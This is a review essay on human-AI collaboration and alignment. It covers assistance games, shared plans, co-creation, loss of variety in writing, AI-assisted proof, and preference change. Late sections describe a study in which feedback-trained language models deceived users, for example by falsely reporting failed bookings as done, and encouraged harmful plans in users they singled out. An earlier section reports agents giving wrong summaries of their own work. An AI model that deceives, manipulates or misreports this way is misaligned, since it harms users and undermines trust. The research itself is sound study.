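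4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before. There it uses the value output to estimate the rest of the reward, and it credits the total to the actions that led there.

The more simulations an action attracts, the more likely the assistant is to take it. The estimated reward in step 3 is

$$\hat R = \sum_\theta \hat p(\theta \mid h')\,R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

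where $\theta$ is a possible house and $h'$ is the history including the two new actions. Suppose the network is 80% sure that a corner of the house is stone. Placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. If it is only 40% sure, placing stone is worth −0.2, and the assistant does better to work on something else until the person's actions reveal more.

During training, the program running the game has access to the true house and the simulated person's actions, so it can directly correct the assistant's predictions of both. PPO had to learn to guess the house and act on its guesses at the same time, using only the score. The table shows how each assistant did with a simulated person on houses that were not in its training.

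| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, rewarded for its own blocks and with extra training on placing them | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and let the policy choose each action directly. The search was therefore useful mainly for training the policy. Memory mattered much more, because in a separate test a version whose network had no memory of earlier moves built nothing useful.

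### The study with real players

Sixteen people then played the game, each building the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an experienced human player, in an order that varied between participants. Nobody told them which assistant they had.

Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they played alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

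This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful partner for real people in a task with a vast number of goals, but weaker evidence that the method works better than the alternatives. The imitation assistant was trained to predict a simulated builder over 10,000 sessions, but it had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full RLHF. They saw no easy way to apply it, because a rater would find it hard to say whether a single step to the left was helpful.

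The players also had the blueprint in front of them, so they never had to decide what kind of house they wanted. And they couldn't talk to the assistant, which had to infer everything from their blocks.

### Combining instructions with actions

When people talk while working together, they leave out whatever the situation makes obvious. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant called CLIPS that interprets what a person says in light of what she is doing. In one puzzle, a player has to reach one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key opens doors of its own colour. She asks, "Can you pass me the red key?", but there are three red keys. CLIPS infers from her movements that she is heading for the yellow gem and picks up the key she needs to reach it.

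CLIPS assumes that the person has a joint plan in mind, covering her own actions and the assistant's, and that her instruction mentions a few important steps of it. For each possible goal $g$, it computes a joint plan $\pi$. It then updates its belief with both kinds of evidence:

$$P(g, \pi \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(g, \pi)\prod_t P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)\,P(a^H_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

Here $u_t$ is what she says at time $t$, $a^H_t$ is what she does and $s_t$ is the state of the puzzle. A language model estimates how likely she would be to use those words if she had that plan. The noisy rationality rule gives the probability of her action. CLIPS then takes the action with the lowest expected cost of reaching her goal, averaged over the goals she might have.

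The formula leaves out the assistant's own actions on purpose. Suppose the assistant has stood still so far. If it treated its inaction as part of the person's plan, it would conclude that she needs no help with her goal, and go on standing still.

CLIPS can also correct an incomplete instruction. When the player asks for one red key but needs two, it fetches both. It can act sensibly even without knowing the goal. If the player asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it chooses the one that leads to both of the gems she might want. In a simulated household, a person puts three plates on the table and asks for forks and knives, and the assistant has to work out that she wants three of each.

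| Evidence used | Probability given to the true goal, gem puzzle | Same, household | Relative length of the plan, gem puzzle | Same, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and actions (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.30 |

One hundred people also judged the gem puzzles and gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67. Their judgments about the player's goal and the best way to help were close to those of CLIPS. But they only looked at the scenarios, and the player that CLIPS helped was simulated. Tan and colleagues wrote the puzzles to cover different kinds of ambiguity, so the results don't show how often such ambiguity comes up in ordinary work.

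CLIPS checks every possible goal in turn, which is easy with four gems but would be impossible with $10^{400}$ houses. It also never asks a question, because its rule for choosing actions assigns no value to learning more about the goal.

### Plans that people can edit

Neither assistant shows its plan, so the person finds out about a mistake only when she sees it happen. Agents built on language models can instead write down their plans. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe a research prototype from Microsoft in which the user and a team of agents share a written plan. The agents can browse the web, write code and work with files.

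The lead agent asks about anything unclear in the request, then lists its proposed steps and assigns each one to an agent. The user can rewrite the steps, comment on them or ask for a new plan, and work starts only when she accepts. For example, if she asks for help buying a Surface laptop charger, the agent might plan to search Amazon, while she knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it. The request isn't ambiguous, so the agent has no reason to ask about it, but the user can spot the problem in the plan and change that step.

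Once the work begins, the user and the agents can pass control back and forth. The user can pause the agents, take over the browser (to choose a different seat on a shuttle bus, for example) and hand the job back. The agents can ask her to complete a step that requires a human, such as a CAPTCHA. If the plan stops working, the lead agent proposes a new one and waits for her approval. It also asks before doing anything it can't undo, such as uploading a file.

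This comes close to what Grosz and Kraus described, with an agreed recipe, a division of work and a way to report trouble. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the plan as a list of plain sentences because users can easily read and edit a list like that. A computer program would allow more complicated plans, but fewer people could check it. The team also told the agents to interrupt the user only as a last resort, a rule they chose by trying out the system because they had no data on when to interrupt.

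The prototype can save a successful plan, such as the steps for booking a shuttle, and reuse it, but it doesn't remember the user's preferences, such as why she chose that seat. Mozannar and colleagues tested it with simulated users and in qualitative studies with real ones. They also ran it on standard benchmarks without a user, which measures the agents' skill but not the benefit of sharing a plan.

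### Working side by side with real people

Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) measured that benefit more directly in *Collaborative Gym*. In their system, a person and an agent share a workspace, such as a document or a data notebook, and both can edit the work or send messages at any time. The agent is notified when something changes, then decides whether to act, send a message or wait.

Ninety-nine people took part in 150 sessions, split evenly between planning a trip, writing the "related work" section of a research paper and analysing a table of data. They compared the joint result with one that an autonomous agent had produced from the original request alone, and preferred the joint result in 86% of cases for travel, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related work. Part of this advantage must come from what people added after the original request, but they may also have liked a result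 better because they had helped to make it.

Satisfaction with the collaboration itself was lowest for the related work sections, at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for data analysis. Many of the writers were experts with firm views on how to organise the papers, and they often had to direct the agent step by step. In data analysis, the agent did most of the coding while people suggested what to look at next.

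Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the agents' sessions with real people. Agents worked without saying what they were doing, didn't report that they had finished, or gave a wrong summary of what they had done. In 40% of sessions they lost track of the situation, for example by repeating a question the person had already answered. The agent in these sessions ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may do better.

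People made up for many of these failures. Every session with a real person produced a finished result, while teams with a simulated user sometimes ran out of steps. With GPT-4o, teams with a simulated user finished about 74% of the travel plans, while the autonomous agent finished 87%. Their finished work was usually better than the agent's, but this comparison leaves out the tasks they failed to finish.

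In a smaller test with professional travel planners and data analysts, Shao and colleagues compared the system with a version that used the same agent but required people and agents to take turns. In each task, 70% of the professionals preferred working without turns. One said the agent "started working like a real teammate".

### When human input helps

In *HAS-Bench*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (July 2026) examined how the amount and type of human input affect the result. They adapted 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining, and ran each one both with an agent working alone and with an agent and a human as equal partners. GPT-4.1 played the human, and real people only checked a sample of the scenarios.

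Working with a partner raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points across five models. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing because it couldn't use what its partner told it. On the research tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 usually submitted a proposal after very little contact with its partner, and none of its proposals passed.

Many of the tasks involve information that only the human partner has, so partnership was bound to help to some extent. Comparing different kinds of input is more informative. Wu and colleagues tested clarification (supplying missing information), feedback on work in progress and control (approving or blocking actions), first separately and then together. Most rows of the table show the share of GPT-4.1's solo failures that the partnership solved. The authorization row shows how often the agent avoided taking a protected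 action without permission.

| What makes the task difficult | Clarification only | Feedback only | Control only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person has information the agent lacks | 48% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| The person has an unstated requirement | 29% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| An action needs authorization | 51% | 54% | 100% | 97% |
| Several people have different requirements | 18% | 35% | 15% | 24% |
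| The work needs repeated checking | 14% | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| The goal changes partway through | 22% | 33% | 11% | 44% |

Clarification works best when a requirement is unstated, because the agent benefits most from learning it before committing to an approach. Several people's differing requirements seem easier to reconcile once there is a draft to discuss. Neither clarification nor feedback can replace a rule requiring the agent to get permission. Allowing all three kinds of input was best only when the goal changed, and that category has just 18 tasks.

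More input could also do harm. In coding and research tasks, Wu and colleagues had the simulated person volunteer information at a fixed point without being asked. This setup solved 27 tasks that the equal partnership had failed, but failed 13 that the partnership had solved. In those 13, the information came too early or distracted the agent.

Changing only the simulated person's style of interaction also shifted GPT-4.1's success rate, by up to 63 points in bargaining and 22 in coding. These effects could be much larger or smaller with real people, because GPT-4.1 also judged the results and simulated users in other studies have been more forthcoming than real ones.

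### Weighing a partner's suggestions

An agent that can't tell useful suggestions from bad ones will do worse because of some of the input it gets. Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, argue that standard preference training produces agents with this weakness. They illustrate it with a logic puzzle in which four cards show U, S, 8 and 9, and players must test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right cards to turn over are U and 9. If a partner suggests turning over 8, a naive agent may agree, even though the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant behind an even number.

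Nath and Krishnaswamy propose rewarding the agent for solving the task while penalising it for changing its answer merely because someone made a suggestion. During training, they compare its response with the one it would give if told that the suggestion wouldn't help, and penalise large differences. In their experiments, agents trained this way were better on average at reaching a shared understanding, but their partners were other AI agents.

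With a human partner, the agent would also need to distinguish suggestions about how to solve a task from suggestions that express a preference. A person can be wrong about which card to turn over, and a good partner should tell her so, but she is a much better authority on whether she wants the window seat. If the agent learned to discount both kinds of suggestion equally, it would get better at solving puzzles but serve her less well.

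### Who decides what in coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines everyday use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It separated planning decisions, such as what to build and when the work is finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change.

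On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four exchanges, and Claude took around ten actions per instruction. It took about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions.

People who knew the subject well delegated more with each instruction, setting off about 12 actions compared with five for novices. Experts also recovered better when a session ran into trouble. Of these troubled sessions, 15% of those with experts ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those with novices. Novices gave up with no code written in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The comparison accounts for the type and value of the work, but it can't prove that expertise caused the difference. A model also rated both expertise and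 success from the same transcripts.

This division of work may be less reassuring for value alignment than it looks. People mostly choose the goals, but the count gives every decision the same weight, even though some execution decisions, such as whether to delete old customer records, can affect what people care about far more than what to name a file. A planning decision that the model attributed to the user may also have begun as a suggestion from Claude. The study covers only interactive sessions, so it omits the substantial share of Claude Code use that involves no human participation.

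## Making things together in writing, design and research

The players in the Minecraft study had a blueprint, so the assistant only had to discover an existing goal. Someone writing a speech or designing a poster usually has no blueprint. She works out what she wants by reacting to drafts, some of which come from the system. *Peeling Back the Layers* (Goodarzi, 2026) contrasts co-creation with a division of labour, in which partners finish their parts separately and assemble them at the end. Co-creators keep merging and building on each other's ideas, and may end up with something neither had in mind.

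The assistance game leaves this out, because its goal $\theta$ never changes. In co-creation, the person's next goal depends on her present one and on the draft $d_t$ she has just read:

$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, d_t)$$

When a user edits an AI's draft, the edit is evidence of what she values at that moment, but making it may also lead her to form a view she didn't hold before. It is then unclear whether the system should serve the goal she would have formed without its drafts or the one she ends up with. If developers reward the system for satisfying the final goal, it could do well by steering her towards one that is easy to satisfy.

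### One speech, step by step

Goodarzi describes co-creation as a loop. The person sets a direction, the system offers options, the person picks and edits, and the system adjusts its next options to fit. The table shows one pass through this loop for the birthday speech, starting with the woman's request for "something warm, not too long".

| Step | What happens | What the system can learn | What it may misread |
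|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | It drafts two openings, one about her father's boat and one about his first job | Nothing yet | Her request, if she meant "warm" as funny and it wrote something sentimental |
| Selection | She picks the boat | She prefers the boat to the job | It may conclude that this is her favourite story, when she would rather tell one it didn't offer |
| Edit | She cuts a joke about him running aground | The joke doesn't belong in this speech | It may conclude that she dislikes teasing, when the joke is simply untrue |
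| New proposal | It adds two more sailing stories, and she keeps them | The stories are acceptable | It may conclude that she always wanted a speech about sailing, when its own draft gave her the idea |

She could explain the edit in a few words ("he never ran aground"). The last misreading is harder to correct, because the record looks the same whether she wanted sailing stories all along or came to like them from reading the drafts, and she may not know which is true.

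A system that learns from what a writer keeps can record a preference the writer doesn't have. Suppose a writer has no preference between funny and serious paragraphs and keeps whatever the system offers. The system's record starts with one of each, and the probability that it offers a funny paragraph equals the share of funny ones in the record so far. Over the next ten paragraphs, every number of funny ones from 0 to 10 is equally likely, so there is a 6 in 11 chance, or 55%, that at least eight of the ten are of the same kind, which would look like a marked preference. If the system tossed a coin each time, the chance would be only 11%.

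### What an accepted suggestion reveals

Real writers do resist AI suggestions, but what they accept is still a poor guide to what they want. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short pieces in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. For 65 of them, GPT-4o suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Its suggestions leaned Western, with pizza and sushi among the most common foods and Christmas as the usual festival.

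Indian participants accepted an average of 25% of the AI suggestions they saw in each task, compared with 19% for Americans. AI text made up 53% of the Indians' essays and 42% of the Americans'. Yet each accepted suggestion sped up the Indians' writing less, so treating acceptance as approval could overstate how well the AI suited them. They also reworked suggestions in slightly more tasks (63.5% against 59.4%), but this gap may be due to chance, because the significance test treats 100 resamplings of the same data as independent measurements.

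Refusals were hardly more informative. Participants pressed the reject key for only 0.6% of the suggestions they didn't take. Otherwise they kept typing, usually within half a second of the suggestion appearing. The noisy rationality rule would count every suggestion they typed past as one they chose against, though they may never have read it.

The AI's suggestions changed what people wrote as well as how fast they wrote it. Indian and American essays on the same topic had a similarity score of 0.48 (out of a maximum of 1) when both groups wrote alone and 0.54 when both had suggestions. The AI also moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing more than it moved American writing towards unaided Indian writing, though both effects were small. Some Indians who used it described their own food and festivals as an outsider might.

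Agarwal and colleagues illustrate how this could happen with an imagined writer who means to name the Bollywood star Shah Rukh Khan as a favourite celebrity. The system suggests Sylvester Stallone, and the writer accepts because Stallone is great too. The acceptance is sincere and deliberate, so a system that learned from it would record an answer that the writer finds acceptable but would not have given without the suggestion.

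### What users notice and what they want to do about it

Typing logs can't show why someone kept or changed a passage. For *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 12 researchers who used language models in their work, in fields from machine learning to the humanities, to keep diaries for two weeks. The participants recorded moments when a model's response didn't fit the situation, noting what they had wanted, what went wrong, what they tried and how it ended. They then met in four groups of three, for about three hours each, to work out what had been at stake and design better ways of responding.

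Many diary entries describe errors, such as invented authors, false quotations, muddled figures and code fixes that ChatGPT called "bulletproof" although they didn't work. No scholar wants a made-up reference, so a system doesn't need to learn anything about a particular user to avoid one. Other entries come closer to a conflict of values. One researcher asked for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another asked for help planning how to handle distress among research participants. The model advised against leaving out people in the middle of a mental health crisis because this would miss part of their lived experience, and the researcher found that advice ethically wrong.

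Most of those who tried to fix a problem rewrote their prompts, one of them "with a bit of angry wording", but in the workshops they wanted other options. Some wanted to adjust what the system did, with sliders for trade-offs between values. Others wanted to understand it first, for example through a world map showing where the material in an answer came from. One proposed separate feedback for "you misunderstood me" and "your answer is invalid". That distinction would be valuable for alignment, because the system should respond to the first complaint by revising its estimate of the person's goal and to the second by revising its work.

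Several groups also wanted to be able to refuse, by discarding an answer or deciding not to use the model at all. One participant proposed a daily limit on use. Refusal is hard for a system that learns through collaboration to use, because someone who stops using it provides no further edits or answers. Its data could easily end up coming mostly from the people who object least. One group thought of alignment as a shared task, with a common library of good prompts and a public display of the environmental impact of everyone's use.

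A study of 12 people can show that these experiences and wishes exist, but not how common they are. Arzberger and colleagues recruited participants through their own academic networks and deliberately defined misalignment broadly. They also gave participants pictures of buttons, sliders and displays to design with, which may partly explain why sliders were popular. Participants often struggled to connect an incident to a value and then turn that value into a design. Nobody built the designs, so there is no evidence yet that people would use them or that the systems would serve people better as a result.

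Some participants also did not much want to take part in this work. One said they knew no prompting tricks and "wasn't really interested to learn". Arzberger and colleagues conclude that participation should be optional, and that developers should stay responsible for harms and defaults even when users help shape a system's behaviour.

### Better stories, less variety

Shared authorship can have a drawback that none of the writers sees, even when all of them are happy with the result. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had had help.

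Access to five AI ideas raised stories' ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness, roughly how publishable a story was, by 9.0%. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on a creativity test. The highest scorers did about as well without help. But stories by writers with access to AI ideas were more alike. Access to one idea moved a story closer to its group's average by about 11% of the range that unaided stories covered.

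Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by asking AI for ideas, but everyone ends up with a narrower range of stories. A system that learns from one writer at a time could serve each writer perfectly and still cause this loss, which it can't detect because variety is a property of the whole collection.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, found the same trade-off and then looked for where in the process a person could do most to restore variety. They collected 427 versions of stories, passing each story through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo carried out each stage. Readers rated the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human ones 4.35. On a measure of variety, the all-AI stories scored 0.19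 and the all-human ones 0.53. For example, two all-AI stories written separately both featured a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

The difference came partly from how people and AI revised. Paraphrasing made up 44% of the AI's changes, and the AI mostly kept the plot it received. People were more willing to drop or transform what they were given. One person turned a draft about a young man asleep on a bench into a story about an AI waking to its first thoughts, and the story's creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75.

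When a person did just one of the jobs and the AI did the rest, planning worked best. Human planning made the stories more varied and kept them as creative as the all-AI ones, and the added variety remained through all the later AI stages. Human revision also added variety but lowered the creativity ratings. Human writing and reviewing added much less variety. The result for reviewing is a problem for co-creation, where the person often spends much of her time commenting on the system's drafts. By then, the AI may already have settled most of the story in its plan.

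The planners in this experiment never saw what the AI did with their plans, so they were dividing the labour rather than co-creating in Goodarzi's sense. They were also strangers doing a short paid task, and the experiment used GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model.

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested whether the loss of variety depends on who supplies the idea. Native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors either without AI, with AI suggesting the metaphors, or with AI only helping to explain a metaphor they had thought of themselves. The table shows each metaphor's average similarity to the others in its group, so a lower number means more variety.

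| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI helped explain the writer's own metaphor | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| AI suggested the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |

The metaphors became less varied when the AI supplied the ideas, but stayed varied when people came up with the ideas and used AI only to write the explanations. Without AI, non-native speakers had produced more varied metaphors than native speakers. This advantage was no longer detectable when the AI made the suggestions, although the narrowing of the gap could be chance. When Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors together with their explanations, they found that the wording had also become more alike in the group that used AI only for explanations.

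Independent readers gave higher ratings to writers who took the AI's ideas, so writers have a reason to use them even though this reduces overall variety. The exception was non-native speakers who worked with the AI in their own language, which improved both their ratings and overall variety. Only 37% of non-native speakers chose to work this way.

Dong and Yakura also had language models simulate the same writers, using their real ages, education and first languages. Even the best simulation, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced only 75% as much variety as people writing without AI. An assistant trained with simulated writers will therefore be exposed to a narrower range of tastes than real writers have.

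Goodarzi suggests slowing the exchange down as another remedy. In a research tool called CoQuest, people had time to reflect while the AI worked, and they got better results than when it answered at once. If this holds more widely, the time a busy diner resents spending on a question about a restaurant may help someone who is still forming an idea.

### When the AI does most of the work

In mathematics, AI now does so much of the work on some problems that researchers are asking what is left for people. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge had seen how two ideas fitted together in a simplified setting, and he guided the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. But *Claude and Levent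 Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics that Claude used.

Alpöge could hand over so much to Claude because the goal was fixed and a computer could check the result. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software verifies every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Part of the check was to confirm that Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already written it in Lean's standard library, and not an easier statement that resembled it. A computer can't check a birthday speech this way, so the woman has to judge each draft herself, and her standard may change as she reads.

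The check established that the proof is correct, but mathematicians also want to know why the theorem is true, so for a while at least, much of the human work comes after the proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof independently and is writing a guide to it with the help of three AI systems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a 265-page draft that still relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove. Alpöge has said that he released the proof before mastering the mathematics around it, and that he means to spend time understanding and explaining it.

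Mathematicians disagree about who should get credit for such work. OpenAI's paper on the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed, lists only the company as its author. According to Computational Complexity's blog post *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI defended this by saying that the whole company had achieved the result, not just the few people who prompted the model and checked the proof. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which thousands of mathematicians have signed and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves authorship for humans.

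One argument for keeping authorship human is that an author has to answer for the work. Computational Complexity notes that most publishers bar AI tools from authorship because the tools cannot take responsibility. When a computer has checked a proof, readers don't have to take anyone's word that it is correct, which weakens the argument, but somebody still has to answer for whether the paper credits earlier work fairly. Some mathematicians refused to sign the declaration because they would sometimes credit an AI that had produced a valid proof. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* replies that keeping authorship human is a political position and doesn't have to follow from a universal definition of an author.

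Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would instead identify what the human added by subtracting everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept or responsibility for the result. By this test, Alpöge would get credit for seeing the connection that set the direction if Claude could not have found it alone, but nobody has shown whether it could. The result of the test can also change as the tools improve, so an idea that earned full credit in August might earn none by December.

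Credit for theorems matters less if the purpose of mathematics is human understanding. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that this understanding has always been the product of mathematical work, and that theorems and proofs are a residue. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want the profession to care less about who proved something first and more about judgment, vision and communication. They suggest that mathematicians use AI to explore, then interpret what it finds and repair the existing literature. They also want departments to judge candidates by talks, discussion and oral examinations instead of relying on papers alone.

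In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the mathematician András Juhász argues that the aim should be to enlarge public knowledge, whether people, AI or both make the discoveries. He thinks people should keep their ability to understand and explore mathematics, but shouldn't leave problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

Until recently, mathematicians could rarely get a theorem without understanding it, so few had to choose between the two. Their writing would have shown an AI system that they valued both, but given it little evidence of which they would give up if they had to. Proofs that nobody yet understands have now made them argue openly about that choice, much as a person can learn whether she wants to tease her father by seeing the joke on the page.

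## How working with AI changes what people want and believe

Most of the methods described so far assume that a person's values don't change while the system learns them. Suppose instead that a woman rates long articles 8 out of 10 and short clips 5. A recommendation system sends her only clips for a month, and she now rates articles 4 and clips 9. The system should have sent articles if it is judged by her first ratings, but it was right to send clips if it is judged by her latest ones. Collecting more ratings won't settle which set to use, because both accurately describe what she wanted at the time.

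*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. People also express different preferences depending on whether they are asked to choose, rate or price the options. An AI system that asks people what they prefer may therefore change their answers.

### Which ratings should count

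Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual model of a decision problem to people who change. In the usual model, the system's action affects only the state of the world. In theirs, it also affects $\theta$, which now stands for the person's whole state of mind, including beliefs and emotions:

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

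This is the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of mind, given the present ones and the system's action $a_t$. Each state of mind has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. If one policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the system should follow it. Otherwise, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to decide which reward functions to use.

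Suppose the woman's ratings change after one month of clips and stay that way. A year of clips then gets a rating of 5 in the first month and 9 in each of the other eleven, for a total of 104, while a year of articles totals 96. A system that adds up her ratings as she gives them will therefore score higher by changing her, as long as it plans more than four months ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have roughly this objective.

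They compared eight possible objectives. The table applies each one to the woman's year, assuming that without the system she would split her time equally between articles and clips and her ratings would stay at 8 and 5.

| Ratings that count | What the system should send | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Those she gives at each moment | Clips (104 against 96) | Changing her pays off if the new ratings are high for long enough |
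| Her last ones | Clips (108 against 96) | Her earlier wishes count for nothing |
| Her first ones | Articles (96 against 60) | The system ignores any later change of mind, however sensible |
| Those she would have had without the system | Articles (96 against 60) | The system can't help her develop further than she would have alone |
| Those at each moment, if the system leaves them as they would have been | Articles (96) | The system may be allowed to do very little |
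| Those for the coming month only | Articles (8 against 5) | The system can't plan ahead, and some harmful influence pays off at once |
| One set that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| Both sets, with the result at least as good by each as having no system | Neither | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Using the first ratings can still give the system a reason to change people, even though it looks like the safe choice. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will dislike it once he becomes one. A system that serves his original ambition will talk him into becoming a poet and then keep him at it, however unhappy he is.

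Making the system short-sighted doesn't solve the problem either. It removes the incentive to spend months changing someone's tastes, but a system that plans only one step ahead will still use clickbait, because clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the reader's trust only later. A system that plans further ahead may avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues proposed the last rule in the table themselves. An equal mix of articles and clips averages 6.5 by either set of ratings. Adding articles makes the mix worse by her later ratings, and adding clips makes it worse by her first ones, so the system must leave the mix alone. It could still find her better articles and better clips, which would improve the mix by both sets of ratings. In their other example, where a system can turn a man into a conspiracy believer who then wants more of the same, the rule allows the system to do nothing.

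The numbers alone can't show which change is welcome. If the articles were television and the clips were running, the example would describe a man who, after a month of exercise, rates television 4 instead of 8 and running 9 instead of 5. Most people would think the system had helped him, although the mathematics is identical. Carroll and colleagues also assumed that the system knows every reward function and how each action will change it. Real systems have to estimate all this, but better estimates wouldn't settle which objective to choose. The researchers remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without settling the theory first.

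### Learning to win over the person who gives feedback

An incentive on paper doesn't guarantee that a system will find a way to act on it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by training language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training that behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Within a few rounds of training, it had learned to:

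- tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, or try to talk them out of the trip;
- encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted support for it;
- leave out the drawbacks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful;
- agree with political views, however extreme.

In those runs, every simulated user could be won over in this way. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users in the therapy setting susceptible. The model learned to recognise these users from their conversations and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The result held even when the conversations no longer described the susceptible users as gullible.

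Any system that aligns itself with each user could exploit the information it gathers about them in the same way. Paid raters are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. Adding standard safety data to the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. When the researchers let the trained models write out their reasoning, the models nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

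All the users were simulated, and the researchers had designed them to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments don't show how many real users would do the same. There is some evidence that real people like assistants that serve them badly. According to the review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that flattering answers can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, but can also make them trust the AI more, prefer it and depend on it. A system trained on ratings from people who prefer flattering answers would learn to flatter them.

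### Errors that grow between people and AI

People can also pick up an error from a system that has no incentive to influence them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment in which 50 people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

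Glickman and Sharot then had fifty new participants do the task with this network. Participants gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change their mind. The answers they gave before seeing the network's were "sad" about half the time at the start, but 61% of the time by the last block of trials. People had absorbed the bias and weren't simply copying the network. When other people took the network's place, the bias didn't grow at either stage.

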